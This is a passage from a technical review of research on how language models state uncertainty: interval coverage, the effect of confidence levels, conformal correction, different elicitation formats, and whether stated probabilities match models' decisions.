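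Coverage was lower for larger quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% when the outcome was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000, and several fell below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. Grouping questions by their outcome exaggerates the decline a little, because the group with the largest outcomes contains more that were surprisingly high. But the outcomes differ by factors of many thousands, so a surprise would move few questions to another group, and most of the decline is probably real.

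### Whether the width follows the requested level

Bahaj and colleagues found that the requested confidence level hardly affected how often the intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals on MMLU questions contained it 67% of the time when the prompt asked for 95% certainty and 69% of the time when it asked for 60%. The intervals were therefore too narrow at the 95% level, where coverage was 28 points below the target, and too wide at the 60% level, where it was 9 points above. A researcher who tested only the 60% level would have concluded that the model was underconfident.

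The correlation between the requested level and interval length was practically zero, at most 0.012 in either direction. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because a few questions with very large answers can dominate it, but the flat hit rates support the same conclusion. The results for the financial and medical questions were similarly flat.

There are two reasons to be careful about concluding that these models ignore confidence levels. First, some questions call for a calculation. A model that is 80% sure of a calculated answer has most of its belief on a single number, so its 60% and 80% intervals should be the same, though its 95% interval should be wider. Second, the prompt may have contained an error. For a requested level of $c\%$, the version printed in the paper's appendix gives the chance of an answer below the lower bound as $(100-c/2)\%$. For a 90% interval this is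 55%, but the correct figure is $(100-c)/2$, or 5%. If the prompts used the printed formula, the models received contradictory instructions.

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, all three did give wider intervals at higher levels, but their coverage fell further short of the target as the level rose. If the models' beliefs were simply too narrow, the shortfall would shrink instead. For example, if a normal distribution is half as wide as it should be, its 80%, 90% and 95% intervals contain the truth 48%, 59% and 67% of the time, so the shortfall shrinks from 32 points to 28. A growing shortfall means either that the models don't widen their intervals enough between levels, or that some of their estimates are too far off for ordinary widening to reach the truth.

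Another test asked for intervals without stating a confidence level. Coverage was 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 75.3% and 73.6% when the prompt asked for 90%. Asking for 90% closed only about a third of the gap between the models' default coverage and the target. This resembles the informativeness account of human intervals, in which people pay limited attention to the stated percentage. GPT-5.1 was asked only to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, and it gave about 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million.

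A model could ignore the percentage and still give wider intervals when it knows less. Qin and Andriushchenko report that every model they tested gave wider intervals when its errors were larger. However, their measure favours this result because it divides both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model always answers "50 to 150". If the true value is 100, the relative width is 1 and the relative error is 0. If the true value is 25, the relative width is 4 and the relative error is 3. The width seems to grow with the error even though the interval never changes. Dividing the width by the interval's midpoint would avoid this.

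Bahaj and colleagues have better evidence on this point, although it comes from older models and only three sets of questions. They divided the length of each interval by the larger of its bounds. These relative lengths were greatest for the financial questions, on which the models did worst, and smallest for MMLU, on which they did best. The models therefore seemed to have some ability to tell which questions were hard, even though they did not follow the requested confidence level.

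### More reasoning and repeated attempts

More reasoning before the answer has mixed effects on intervals. On the forecasting questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65.4% to 72.6%, but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 2.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.9. GPT-5.1's coverage was best at medium effort (78.4%) and slightly lower at high effort than at low.

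For population statistics, more effort produced wider intervals relative to the estimates, but coverage did not change significantly when Hobor and colleagues pooled the models. Differences in which questions each model answered complicate this comparison. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its token allowance before replying, but it answered all of them at high effort. Its low-effort results therefore come from a small set of questions that were probably easier than average.

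An interval, like a token probability read after one piece of reasoning, may leave out the chance that the model would have reasoned differently. In one of the data-analysis tasks, the true effect was 0.42, but the data allowed several methods of adjustment, which gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82. Over three attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, then 0.20, then 0.82. An interval calculated from any one of these analyses covers the error expected if the method is right, but not the uncertainty about which method to use.

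Combining the intervals from several attempts captures some of this variation. Bahaj and colleagues formed each combined interval from the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound in three of GPT-4o-mini's replies to the same question. Average coverage rose from 18% to 34% on the financial questions, from 60% to 71% on the medical ones and from 68% to 76% on MMLU. Averaging the bounds brought no such gain. Taking the outermost bounds never narrows an interval, so coverage could not fall, and a measure such as the Winkler score is needed to judge whether the extra width was worthwhile.

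Showing GPT-4o-mini its earlier answers and asking it for an improved interval reduced coverage to 15%, 51% and 59% on the three sets. Coverage stayed about the same when the model instead picked the best of its earlier intervals.

### What a "95% confidence interval" asks for

The strikingly low coverage for population statistics may partly come from the wording. One of the prompts reads: "Estimate the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely high in Conscientiousness", and then asks for "a 95% confidence interval". In published surveys, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from questioning some people instead of everyone. For a percentage $p$ from a sample of $n$ people, the usual interval is

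$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With an estimate of 18% and a sample of 1,000, this gives 15.6% to 20.4%. A model could give this interval because it is typical of surveys in its training data, without meaning that it is 95% sure of its own estimate. If the true value is 40%, the model's estimate is poor, but the narrow interval isn't evidence of how sure it was. Hobor and colleagues say they want a "credible interval", which does refer to belief, but their example prompt uses the term "confidence interval".

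The wording that Bahaj and colleagues used rules out interpreting the interval as sampling error, because it specifies how sure the model should be that the answer falls between the bounds. The forecasting prompt asks for a "prediction interval" for a future number, which also makes that interpretation unlikely. In the data-analysis tasks, the interval should include sampling error because the model estimates the effect from a sample. But an interval that included only sampling error would be too narrow when the measurements are noisy, and this may have contributed to the low coverage there.

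Models are overprecise even when the wording is clear, so the ambiguity can't explain all of their overprecision. It could explain much of the difference between Claude Opus 4.5's results in the two studies, although the questions also differed. To separate these two causes, a researcher could ask the same 400 questions again with the instruction "you should be 95% sure that the true percentage lies between these bounds". If coverage rose sharply while the estimates stayed the same, that would suggest the original intervals mostly reflected how models interpret a statistical term.

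### Correcting the intervals afterwards

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, a researcher who knows the answers to some of the questions can use them to work out how much to widen the intervals for the rest. Conformal prediction does this and guarantees a chosen average coverage without assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

Suppose a model gives estimates and 90% intervals for the heights of nine lighthouses, and a researcher who knows the true heights divides the error of each estimate by the full width of its interval. From smallest to largest, the results are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. If each estimate is in the middle of its interval, the interval contains the true height only when the result is 0.5 or less. This is true for four of the nine lighthouses, so coverage was 44%. The model then estimates that a tenth lighthouse is 100 feet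 tall, with an interval of 95 to 105. If this lighthouse is of the same kind as the others, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order. There is therefore a 90% chance that its result isn't the largest, in which case the error is at most 2.0 times the width of the interval, or 20 feet. The corrected interval is 80 to 120 feet.

In general, with $n$ known answers and a target of $1-\alpha$, the researcher ranks the results from smallest to largest and uses the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. A 90% target needs at least nine known answers and a 95% target at least nineteen. Hobor and colleagues applied this method separately to each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset, using 30% of the responses to fit the correction. Each group had at most 30 known answers, so a 95% target uses the largest result, and one very bad estimate can determine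 the width of every corrected interval in the group. Hobor and colleagues treat 15 known answers as enough, which is slightly too few to guarantee 95%.

After the correction, coverage came close to 95% for most groups. The multiplier was typically between 2 and 5, and Hobor and colleagues describe the corrected intervals as 2 to 5 times as wide. But their formula, like the lighthouse example, extends the interval by that many full widths on each side of its center, so the intervals become 4 to 10 times as wide. This also fits the original coverage of 9% to 44% better. With normal errors, intervals that need to be 4 to 10 times as wide to reach 95% would have coverage of 16% to 38%, whereas a factor of 2 to 5 would imply 30% to 67%.

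Wider intervals can be better forecasts. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), the correction cut the Winkler score of 99% intervals by 54%. But the correction's guarantee applies only to the average over similar questions, so corrected intervals could contain the true value for every easy question and miss it for many hard ones.

The guarantee can also fail when conditions change after the correction. Two studies measured the drop in coverage when the same method is used to produce sets of possible answers instead of numeric intervals. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), sets calibrated to 90% coverage reached only 73.9% when the model was under pressure from a unanimous wrong answer. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested four small open models on exam questions with a coverage target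 of 70%. Coverage was within 2 points of the target when the model ran with the settings used for the correction, but averaged 15 to 22 points below it when the settings differed.

The correction would restore average coverage even if the model chose its widths at random, so its success isn't strong evidence that the models' overconfidence is systematic, although Hobor and colleagues take it as confirmation. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal prediction is applied to an existing forecaster and does not test whether a model can produce good intervals by itself. The corrected interval of 80 to 120 feet combines the model's answer with the researcher's record of its past errors, so it doesn't show what the model believed about the tenth lighthouse.

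A comparison could still show whether the original widths contain useful information. The researcher would correct the model's intervals as above, then make a second set by extending the same estimates by one fixed percentage on either side. Both sets would have the target coverage on average. If the model's corrected intervals had a better Winkler score on new questions, its original widths would reflect which of its estimates were doubtful, even though they were all too small.

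## The same quantity asked about in different formats

Low coverage shows that a model's intervals are too narrow, but not whether the question's format contributes. In the experiments on people, participants were much less overconfident when they chose between answers or judged an existing interval than when they produced their own. To test whether models share this pattern, a researcher has to ask the same model about the same quantities in at least two formats. The closest studies each make part of that comparison.

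### Written intervals and token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues compared two formats on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is 10¹³, which the model would write as the exponent 13. In the first format, the model could reason briefly before writing an interval, with a lower and an upper exponent, at a requested confidence level. In the second, a separate query, the model had to reply with a single integer, and the researchers read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens.

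To turn these probabilities into an interval, they rescaled them to add up to 100% and collected integers, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the requested level. The lowest and highest integers collected became the ends of the interval. Suppose a model gives 50% to the integer 13, 25% to 12, 14% to 14 and 11% to 22. The three most likely integers add up to 89%, so a 90% interval must also include 22 and runs from 12 to 22.

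The comparison covers only GPT-4o-mini, because the other vendors did not provide enough token probabilities.

| Level | Coverage, written | Coverage, from tokens | Winkler score, written | Winkler score, from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

At the 90% level, the same model looks overconfident by 27 points in one format and by 5 in the other. But the token method produces wider intervals than the 90% level requires. In the example above, the 90% set holds all of the model's probability, and the interval also includes the exponents from 15 to 21, to which the model assigned no probability. Epstein and colleagues describe one way of counting coverage that uses only the collected integers and another that uses the whole interval, but they don't make clear which produced these figures. They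 also describe flattening or sharpening the token probabilities by an amount fitted to 500 training questions, yet say elsewhere that the method needs no such fitting. If the figures include this adjustment, the token intervals received a correction that the written ones did not.

The Winkler scores, where lower is better, suggest how much wider the token intervals were. Each power of ten by which an interval misses the truth adds 20 points at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level. If each method's average width $w$ and average miss $d$ were the same at both levels, the written intervals would satisfy $w+20d=27.9$ and $w+200d=237.6$. This gives a width of about 5 powers of ten and an average miss of 1.2, counting hits as zero. The same calculation gives the token intervals a width of 16 and an average miss of 0.9. At the 90% level, the token intervals' extra width adds 11 points and their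 smaller misses remove only 6, so they score worse. At the 99% level, the smaller misses remove 58 points, so the token intervals score better. A few questions with a stray integer like the 22 above could account for much of the extra width.

Widening the written intervals by a fixed amount, as in the conformal correction, gave scores of 20.8, 42.7 and 109.0, better than those of the token intervals at every level. The token probabilities made the model look less overconfident, but this experiment gives no reason to think they identified doubtful estimates any better.

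The two queries also differed in whether the model could reason first. Committing to one line of reasoning can narrow an interval, so part of the gap may come from the reasoning rather than the format.

Repeated answers can also make a model look more certain than its stated distribution does. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B named only two airports when asked 300 times for a single travel destination. When asked once for a whole distribution, it spread its probability over 35. The question was about travellers' preferences rather than a fact, but the result shows that GPT-4o-mini's pattern is not a general rule about which format makes a model look more certain.

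### A model that uses only part of its belief

Epstein and colleagues explain the low coverage of written intervals with what they call a perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has a full distribution for the answer but works with only one continuous slice of it in each query. The slice holds a share $b$ of the probability, its position is random, and the model treats it as the whole distribution. An interval meant to hold a share $L$ of the belief then holds only that share of the slice, so if the full distribution is well calibrated,

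$$\text{coverage}=b\,L.$$

With $b=0.65$, coverage should be 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fit is tolerable, but a constant 62% would fit at least as well. Low levels would better distinguish the hypothesis from constant coverage, because it predicts that a 60% interval should contain the truth only 39% of the time.

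Results from other studies are mixed. When Bahaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 95% intervals on MMLU questions, coverage was 67%. Under the hypothesis, that would require $b=0.71$, so coverage at the 60% level should have been 42%, but it was 69%. Their prompt may have contained a faulty formula, so the result does not firmly refute the hypothesis. The three newer models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several levels fit the hypothesis better, because their coverage fell further short as the requested level rose. With $b=0.65$, the shortfall should grow from 28 points at the 80% level to 33 at the 95% level.

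The hypothesis also predicts that repeated intervals will move about. For the lighthouse, whose height the model puts at 100 feet with a standard deviation of 10, one 90% interval might run from 82 to 103 feet and another from 97 to 118. Epstein and colleagues prove that the honest interval can be recovered from such replies without knowing $b$. Let the position of a value be the share of the full distribution below it, and let the requested level be $1-\alpha$. The slice starts at a random position between 0 and $1-b$, and the lower end of the interval lies $\alpha b/2$ beyond the start. The lower ends are therefore spread evenly over a range of length $1-b$, and the point with a share $\alpha/2$ of them below it is at position

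$$\frac{\alpha b}{2}+\frac{\alpha}{2}(1-b)=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

For a 90% interval, this means taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and, by the same argument, the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues report no experiment with this method, though one would test their hypothesis directly.

The idea resembles the naive sampling model of human intervals, which predicts that the range of four or five remembered cases will contain the true value 60% to 67% of the time. Either account can therefore explain why coverage levels off near 65% even when the prompt specifies 99%.

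### Three ways to describe one distribution

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for whole distributions instead of intervals. The 178 questions are about averages and proportions computed from data on jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The researchers chose the conditions defining each group at random so that few answers would appear in published sources. In the prompt they used to compare methods, they explained that the standard deviation should express uncertainty about the average, not variation between individuals. This avoids one of the ambiguities of a "95% confidence interval".

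The study compared three methods of eliciting a probability distribution from OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o. In the direct method, the model gave the parameters of a distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal curve. In the quantile method, it gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the mean–variance method, it gave a best guess and a standard deviation, and could choose the type of distribution.

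The elicitation method made little difference to how accurate the models' estimates were, but it changed how much uncertainty they reported, and therefore their calibration. The direct method worked best for o4-mini, which reasons before answering, and the quantile method worked best for GPT-4o. In both cases, the best method was the one that led the model to report more uncertainty.

People's intervals also improved when Soll and Klayman asked for each end separately, which resembles GPT-4o's improvement with percentiles but not o4-mini's result. But the three prompts differ in more than format. Only the direct prompt requires the model to propose at least three pairs of mean and standard deviation and work out the 68% and 95% intervals each implies, so o4-mini may have benefited from comparing several widths.

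Under the direct method, even the best of the six models in the main test were overconfident. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, the interval had to extend up to two of the model's own standard deviations from the mean to cover 80% of the true values for jobs and health, and up to three for company finance. But the model supplies the width in all three methods, so the study can't show whether the same model would do better when judging a given interval.

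### Judging an interval of a given width

LifeEval is the test by Michael and colleagues in which a model rates its own guesses of people's ages at death. This is interval evaluation, except that the model chooses the centre and the question fixes only the radius, from 1 to 20 years. The 808 questions vary the person's sex and the age the person has already reached. Each guess has a known probability of success because the US Social Security Administration publishes the chance of dying at every age. If $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age, a guess $g$ with radius $r$ succeeds with probability

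$$\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i.$$

This removes a source of noise, because the researcher can compare each stated probability with the correct one instead of only counting hits and misses against a single true value per question.

Averaged over eleven models, confidence was 34.2% for a radius of one year, and the true probability was 9.6%. For a radius of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest. Testing only the 20-year radius would have made the models look underconfident.

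The five models that reason before answering had an average confidence of 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%. For the six others, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as one minus the success probability of the best possible guess, and the last column of the table gives the increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty. A value near 0 means confidence falls about as much as difficulty rises, and a value near 1 means confidence hardly changes.

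| Model | Average confidence | True probability | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3 gave about the same confidence for being within one year as for being within 20. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but they may have memorised the official tables. Michael and colleagues used a second model as a judge, and it flagged strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of both models' responses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 responses, yet its average confidence was also within two points of the true probability. Judging intervals well therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on memorising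 the answer.

This resembles the lower bias of people who evaluated intervals rather than produced them. But LifeEval never asks a model to produce a 90% interval for an age at death. The lowest coverage rates for produced intervals, such as the 9% to 44% that Hobor and colleagues found for 95% intervals, are for other quantities and mostly other models.

### Why hard questions look overconfident

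The pattern in LifeEval is known as the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reported it in three models before Michael and colleagues presented its discovery in AI as new. Those models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does.

The same effect appears when models choose between answers. GPT-4o's average confidence was 14 points below its accuracy on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and 50 points above it on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school test. In LifeEval, where it evaluated intervals, it was overconfident by 5 points. Interval evaluation therefore seems to make GPT-4o more overconfident than choosing between answers if LifeEval is compared with the reading questions, but less overconfident if it is compared with the logic puzzles. The questions affect the results so much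 here that a comparison between formats means little unless the questions are the same.

Random error alone can make the same model look both underconfident and overconfident. Suppose half of a set of intervals have a 90% chance of containing the truth and half have a 50% chance. A model assigns the correct probability to three quarters of each kind and the other probability to the rest. Its average confidence is 70%, which matches the overall share of intervals that contain the truth. But it gives the 90% intervals an average of only 80%, so it looks underconfident about them. It also looks overconfident about the intervals it rates at 90%, because a quarter of them have only a 50% chance and so only 80% of the group contain the truth.

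In LifeEval, models gave an average probability of 80.5% to intervals with a 92.0% chance of success, while intervals that models produce at the 90% level usually contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. These results are not enough to show that models are underconfident when they evaluate intervals and overconfident when they produce them, because the LifeEval figure groups intervals by their true probability and production tests group them by the level requested. As the example shows, random error pushes the two figures in opposite directions. A fair test would compare confidence and coverage over the same set of intervals.

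Michael and colleagues also planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE on the questions with fixed options, and token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. But the models reasoned first, and their reasoning often named the answer before its token probability was measured. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their method. Because of it, the comparison provides little evidence about which format better reflects a model's uncertainty before it settles on an answer.

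### Two questions about one event

A cleaner test uses events whose correct probability follows from the information in the prompt. Chen and Li (2026) built 1,000 small problems of this type in *Probability Contracts*. In one, a population has four groups with 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and a sensor reading has a probability of 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 in those groups, respectively. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which total 158.5. The event covers the first two groups, so its probability is 110/158.5, or 69%.

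Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for use in decisions, gave this event 84% when asked for its probability and 97% when the request listed the event and its opposite as options. Across all 1,000 problems, the two answers differed by 19 points on average. Repeating the same request changed the answer by only 2 points, so random variation can't explain most of the gap. Three other setups, all using small models, had average gaps of 6, 11 and 21 points.

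Both requests had the same correct probability and gave the same information, so this is good evidence that a model's probability can depend on the format. It doesn't show that models follow the human pattern, because neither request involves an interval and the average gap doesn't show which format gave the higher probability. Some of the disagreement may also come from how models handle answer labels. When Chen and Li asked the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B about an event and its opposite separately, the two probabilities added up to about 180%. When they reversed the order of "no" and "yes" and swapped the labels attached to them, the average excess over 100% fell from 80 points to 44.

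Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, come closer to interval evaluation. They showed fifteen models a stock's daily returns for the past 60 trading days and asked how likely the next return was to fall in a given range. The ranges had edges at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. They asked each of 14 questions about the same stock and day in a separate session, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

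When probabilities contradict each other, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit, known as a Dutch book. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a stock return between minus one and zero standard deviations, 38.33% to one between zero and one, and 81.67% to one between minus one and one. The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys the first two bets and sells the third at these prices gains 3.34 cents per dollar of payout whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar divide this gain by the total amount of the three bets and get a profit of 1.1%.

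They search for the most profitable combination of bets. The maximum profit equals the smallest amount by which the worst-fitting probability has to change to make all the probabilities consistent. This averaged 0.2 percentage points for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The results also depended on the prompt, and irrelevant details could increase inconsistency tenfold.

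If a model is as consistent as GPT-OSS-120B was in the basic test, the probabilities it gives for different ranges effectively describe one distribution. A researcher could use narrower ranges to find the 5th and 95th percentiles of that distribution, then ask the model for a 90% interval in a new session. If that interval were much narrower than the range between the two percentiles, asking for an interval would probably be the cause. Andrews and Sarkar did not ask for intervals, so this comparison has yet to be made.

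Smaller models may not report confidence consistently enough for such a test. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats for reporting confidence and set a minimum correlation of 0.60 for treating the reports as measures of one stable quantity. All three correlations were well below that, and one was slightly negative, at −0.07. Which answers were reported as doubtful therefore depended on the format, and a general shift up or down in confidence can't explain that.

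### People and models on the same measure

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a study that would compare people and models directly. Moore, who co-authored the LifeEval study, posted the design on a platform where researchers forecast experimental results. Forecasting closed on June 5, and the entry gives no results. Participants would report a whole distribution, and the study would measure its mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the centre. The mean absolute deviation for the lighthouse belief would be about 8 feet. A person or model is overprecise if the reported distribution has a smaller deviation than the true one.

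This measure separates width from accuracy. A model that puts the lighthouse at 150 feet with a sensible spread will miss the truth, which would be evidence of overconfidence under coverage but not overprecision under Moore's measure. However, Moore's measure requires a true distribution, which exists for quantities that vary, such as temperatures or ages at death, but not for the height of one lighthouse.

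The format may hide the error it is meant to measure. *Wide of the mark* (2015) reports an experiment in which people's stated probabilities formed a distribution that was flatter on average than the actual one. The paper concludes that people's overprecision doesn't come from overly narrow beliefs. Moore and Healy, by contrast, found that students were overprecise even when they stated whole distributions. Stating a distribution can also change what people say next. In ten studies of predictions about sports and other people's preferences, Hu and Simmons (2023) found that it usually increased overconfidence in the prediction, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed.

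*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) gave ChatGPT ten years of monthly returns for each of 10,000 randomly chosen cases and asked for 80% intervals, a format modeled on a survey of company executives. The model's intervals were miscalibrated, but much less so than the executives'. ChatGPT could see the usual variation in the data it was given, so the result may reflect access to that data more than skill at judging uncertainty. Comparing people and models in one format also doesn't show whether either would be better calibrated in another.

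### How much of the human pattern recurs

Models are clearly overprecise, as people are. The intervals they produce contain the truth too rarely in every study that has tested them at the 90% level or above, and some models do worse than people. Models also show the hard-easy effect found in people, although reasoning models show less of it in LifeEval.

There is weaker evidence that format affects models' overconfidence in the same way as people's. GPT-4o-mini's written intervals had much lower coverage than those from its token probabilities, but the token method favoured wide intervals, and people have no equivalent of a token probability. Reasoning models evaluated lifespan intervals with little average bias, but nobody asked them to produce such intervals. Chen and Li found large disagreements between answers to two requests about the same event, but neither request involved an interval.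 These results make it likely that some models would repeat the human pattern, but no result shows the full pattern in one model on one set of quantities.

The human pattern may hold for recent reasoning models but not for older ones. Claude Haiku 3 overestimated its chances in LifeEval by 27 points, so evaluation does not eliminate overconfidence in that model.

### The missing experiment

The experiment needs several hundred quantities drawn at random from defined sets. LifeEval could supply one set, since the life tables give the exact probability for any interval a model produces. Unpublished statistics like those in *OPENESTIMATE* could supply another, for which memory of a table is no help. Each model would answer in separate sessions, with the same allowance for reasoning:

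| Task | What the model receives | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The quantity and a level of 90% | A lower and an upper bound |
| Evaluation | The quantity and the interval it produced, without the level or its source | The probability that the truth lies inside |
| Choice | The quantity and a threshold | The likelier side and the probability that it is right |

Researchers should draw the thresholds at random from the same distribution as the true values. The production prompt should say "you should be 90% sure that the true value lies between these bounds", which rules out an interval that covers only sampling error. The evaluation prompt shouldn't mention that the interval is the model's own, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that such a label raises confidence. The evaluation should also include versions of the interval that are half and twice as wide. A model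 that gives 90% to all three versions is repeating a default number rather than judging the interval.

Part of this experiment needs no answer key. Let $C$ be the coverage of the produced intervals and $E$ the average probability the model later gives them. Overconfidence is $90\%-C$ in production and $E-C$ in evaluation. The difference between the formats is

$$(90\%-C)-(E-C)=90\%-E,$$

which doesn't depend on $C$. Researchers could therefore measure it on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. They need the true values only to tell which format is closer to the truth and to score the choices.

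The main explanations make different predictions. Suppose first that the model's belief is a single normal distribution half as wide as it should be. The perception tunnel with $b=0.65$ and the naive sampling model with four remembered cases give similar coverage.

| Explanation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Probability given to its own interval | Overconfidence in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief half as wide as it should be | 59% | 90% | 10 points |
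| Perception tunnel, new slice each time | 59% | 77% | 10 points |
| New sample of four cases each time | 54% | 54% | 10 points |
| Narrow intervals given to be informative | Below 90% | Close to coverage | Close to zero |

The perception tunnel explanation predicts that the model will be overconfident by 10 points. The threshold falls outside the slice 35% of the time, and the model is then certain of its choice. Its confidence averages 75% the rest of the time, which makes 84% overall, but only 74% of its choices are right. Two other explanations predict nearly the same gap for different reasons, so the model's choices can't distinguish between the three. The probability that the model gives to its own interval can, because the three explanations predict 54%, 77% and 90%. With 500 quantities, differences that large would be far too big to be due to chance.

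A model may reason differently in each session and reach a different estimate. It would then give less than 90% to an interval from another session even if it reported its uncertainty faithfully both times. To measure this effect, the researcher can ask for each interval ten times, fit a distribution to each reply, and calculate the probability that each distribution assigns to the other nine intervals. If this probability averages 77% and the model's evaluations do too, changing estimates explain the whole gap from 90%. If the evaluations are much lower, the model is more certain when it produces an interval than when it judges one, as people are.

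## Whether a model's decisions match the confidence it reports

A model could report the same probability in every format and still base its decisions on something else. If a single degree of belief underlies a model's answers, it should predict the model's decisions as well as its reports. A model that puts 69% on the lighthouse being under 105 feet should accept a bet that wins two points if it is and loses one if it isn't. If told to answer only when it is more than 80% sure, the same model should decline to say whether the height is above or below 105 feet.

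A model may have no underlying belief that guides both its stated probabilities and its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that a stated probability is just text, unconnected to the model's other answers or decisions. A question about a probability and an offer of a bet would then be two prompts with separately learned responses, which would be enough to explain why the results depend on format. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) comes close to this view. When models chose between pairs of options in artificial tasks, their choices followed patterns but were seldom exactly the same across rewordings and repeated samples. When asked directly what had driven a choice, the models were only partly accurate. The paper concludes that its evidence supports at most a weak kind of belief, specific to the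 decision at hand.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This view makes the dispute partly testable, whereas a definition of belief that doesn't mention actions settles much less. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes defining a model's credence in a statement as the probability that it assents, divided by the total probability that it assents or dissents. A model that would say "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 20% of the time and something evasive otherwise then has a credence of 75%. This definition gives every model a credence in every statement, whether or not that credence is related to what the model does next.

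### Decisions that carry more information than the report

Yamin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models stated with the decisions they made in four medical diagnosis tasks. They gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

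If the stated probability $p$ sums up everything the model knows about the patient's condition, then among patients with the same $p$, the decision $a$ should carry no further information about who is really ill. With $\theta$ for the true condition, the requirement is

$$a \perp \theta \mid p,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the illness by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, but for heart disease the reduction was 10% even for GPT-5 with high effort, and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Fitting a calibration curve to the stated probabilities did not make them pass.

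A model can fail this test even if it has a single belief about each patient. Suppose it accurately believes that half of its patients have an 80% chance of being ill and the other half a 20% chance. It always diagnoses the first group and never the second, but its written probability is noisy, and a quarter of the time it writes 20% when it believes 80%, or the reverse. Of the patients for whom it writes 80%, 65% are ill, but the rate is 80% among those it diagnosed and 20% among those it didn't. Knowing the decision therefore makes it much easier to predict who is ill, even when the written probability is already known and both come from the same belief. The failures show that the written number is an imperfect measure of what the model acts on, but they don't show that the model has no belief to measure.

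Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shift consistently towards treating the patient as ill as the stated probability rises. In nine combinations they clearly did, in six the results were compatible with a flat or rising pattern, and only Llama on the fever task clearly departed from this pattern.

### One belief inferred from sixteen answers

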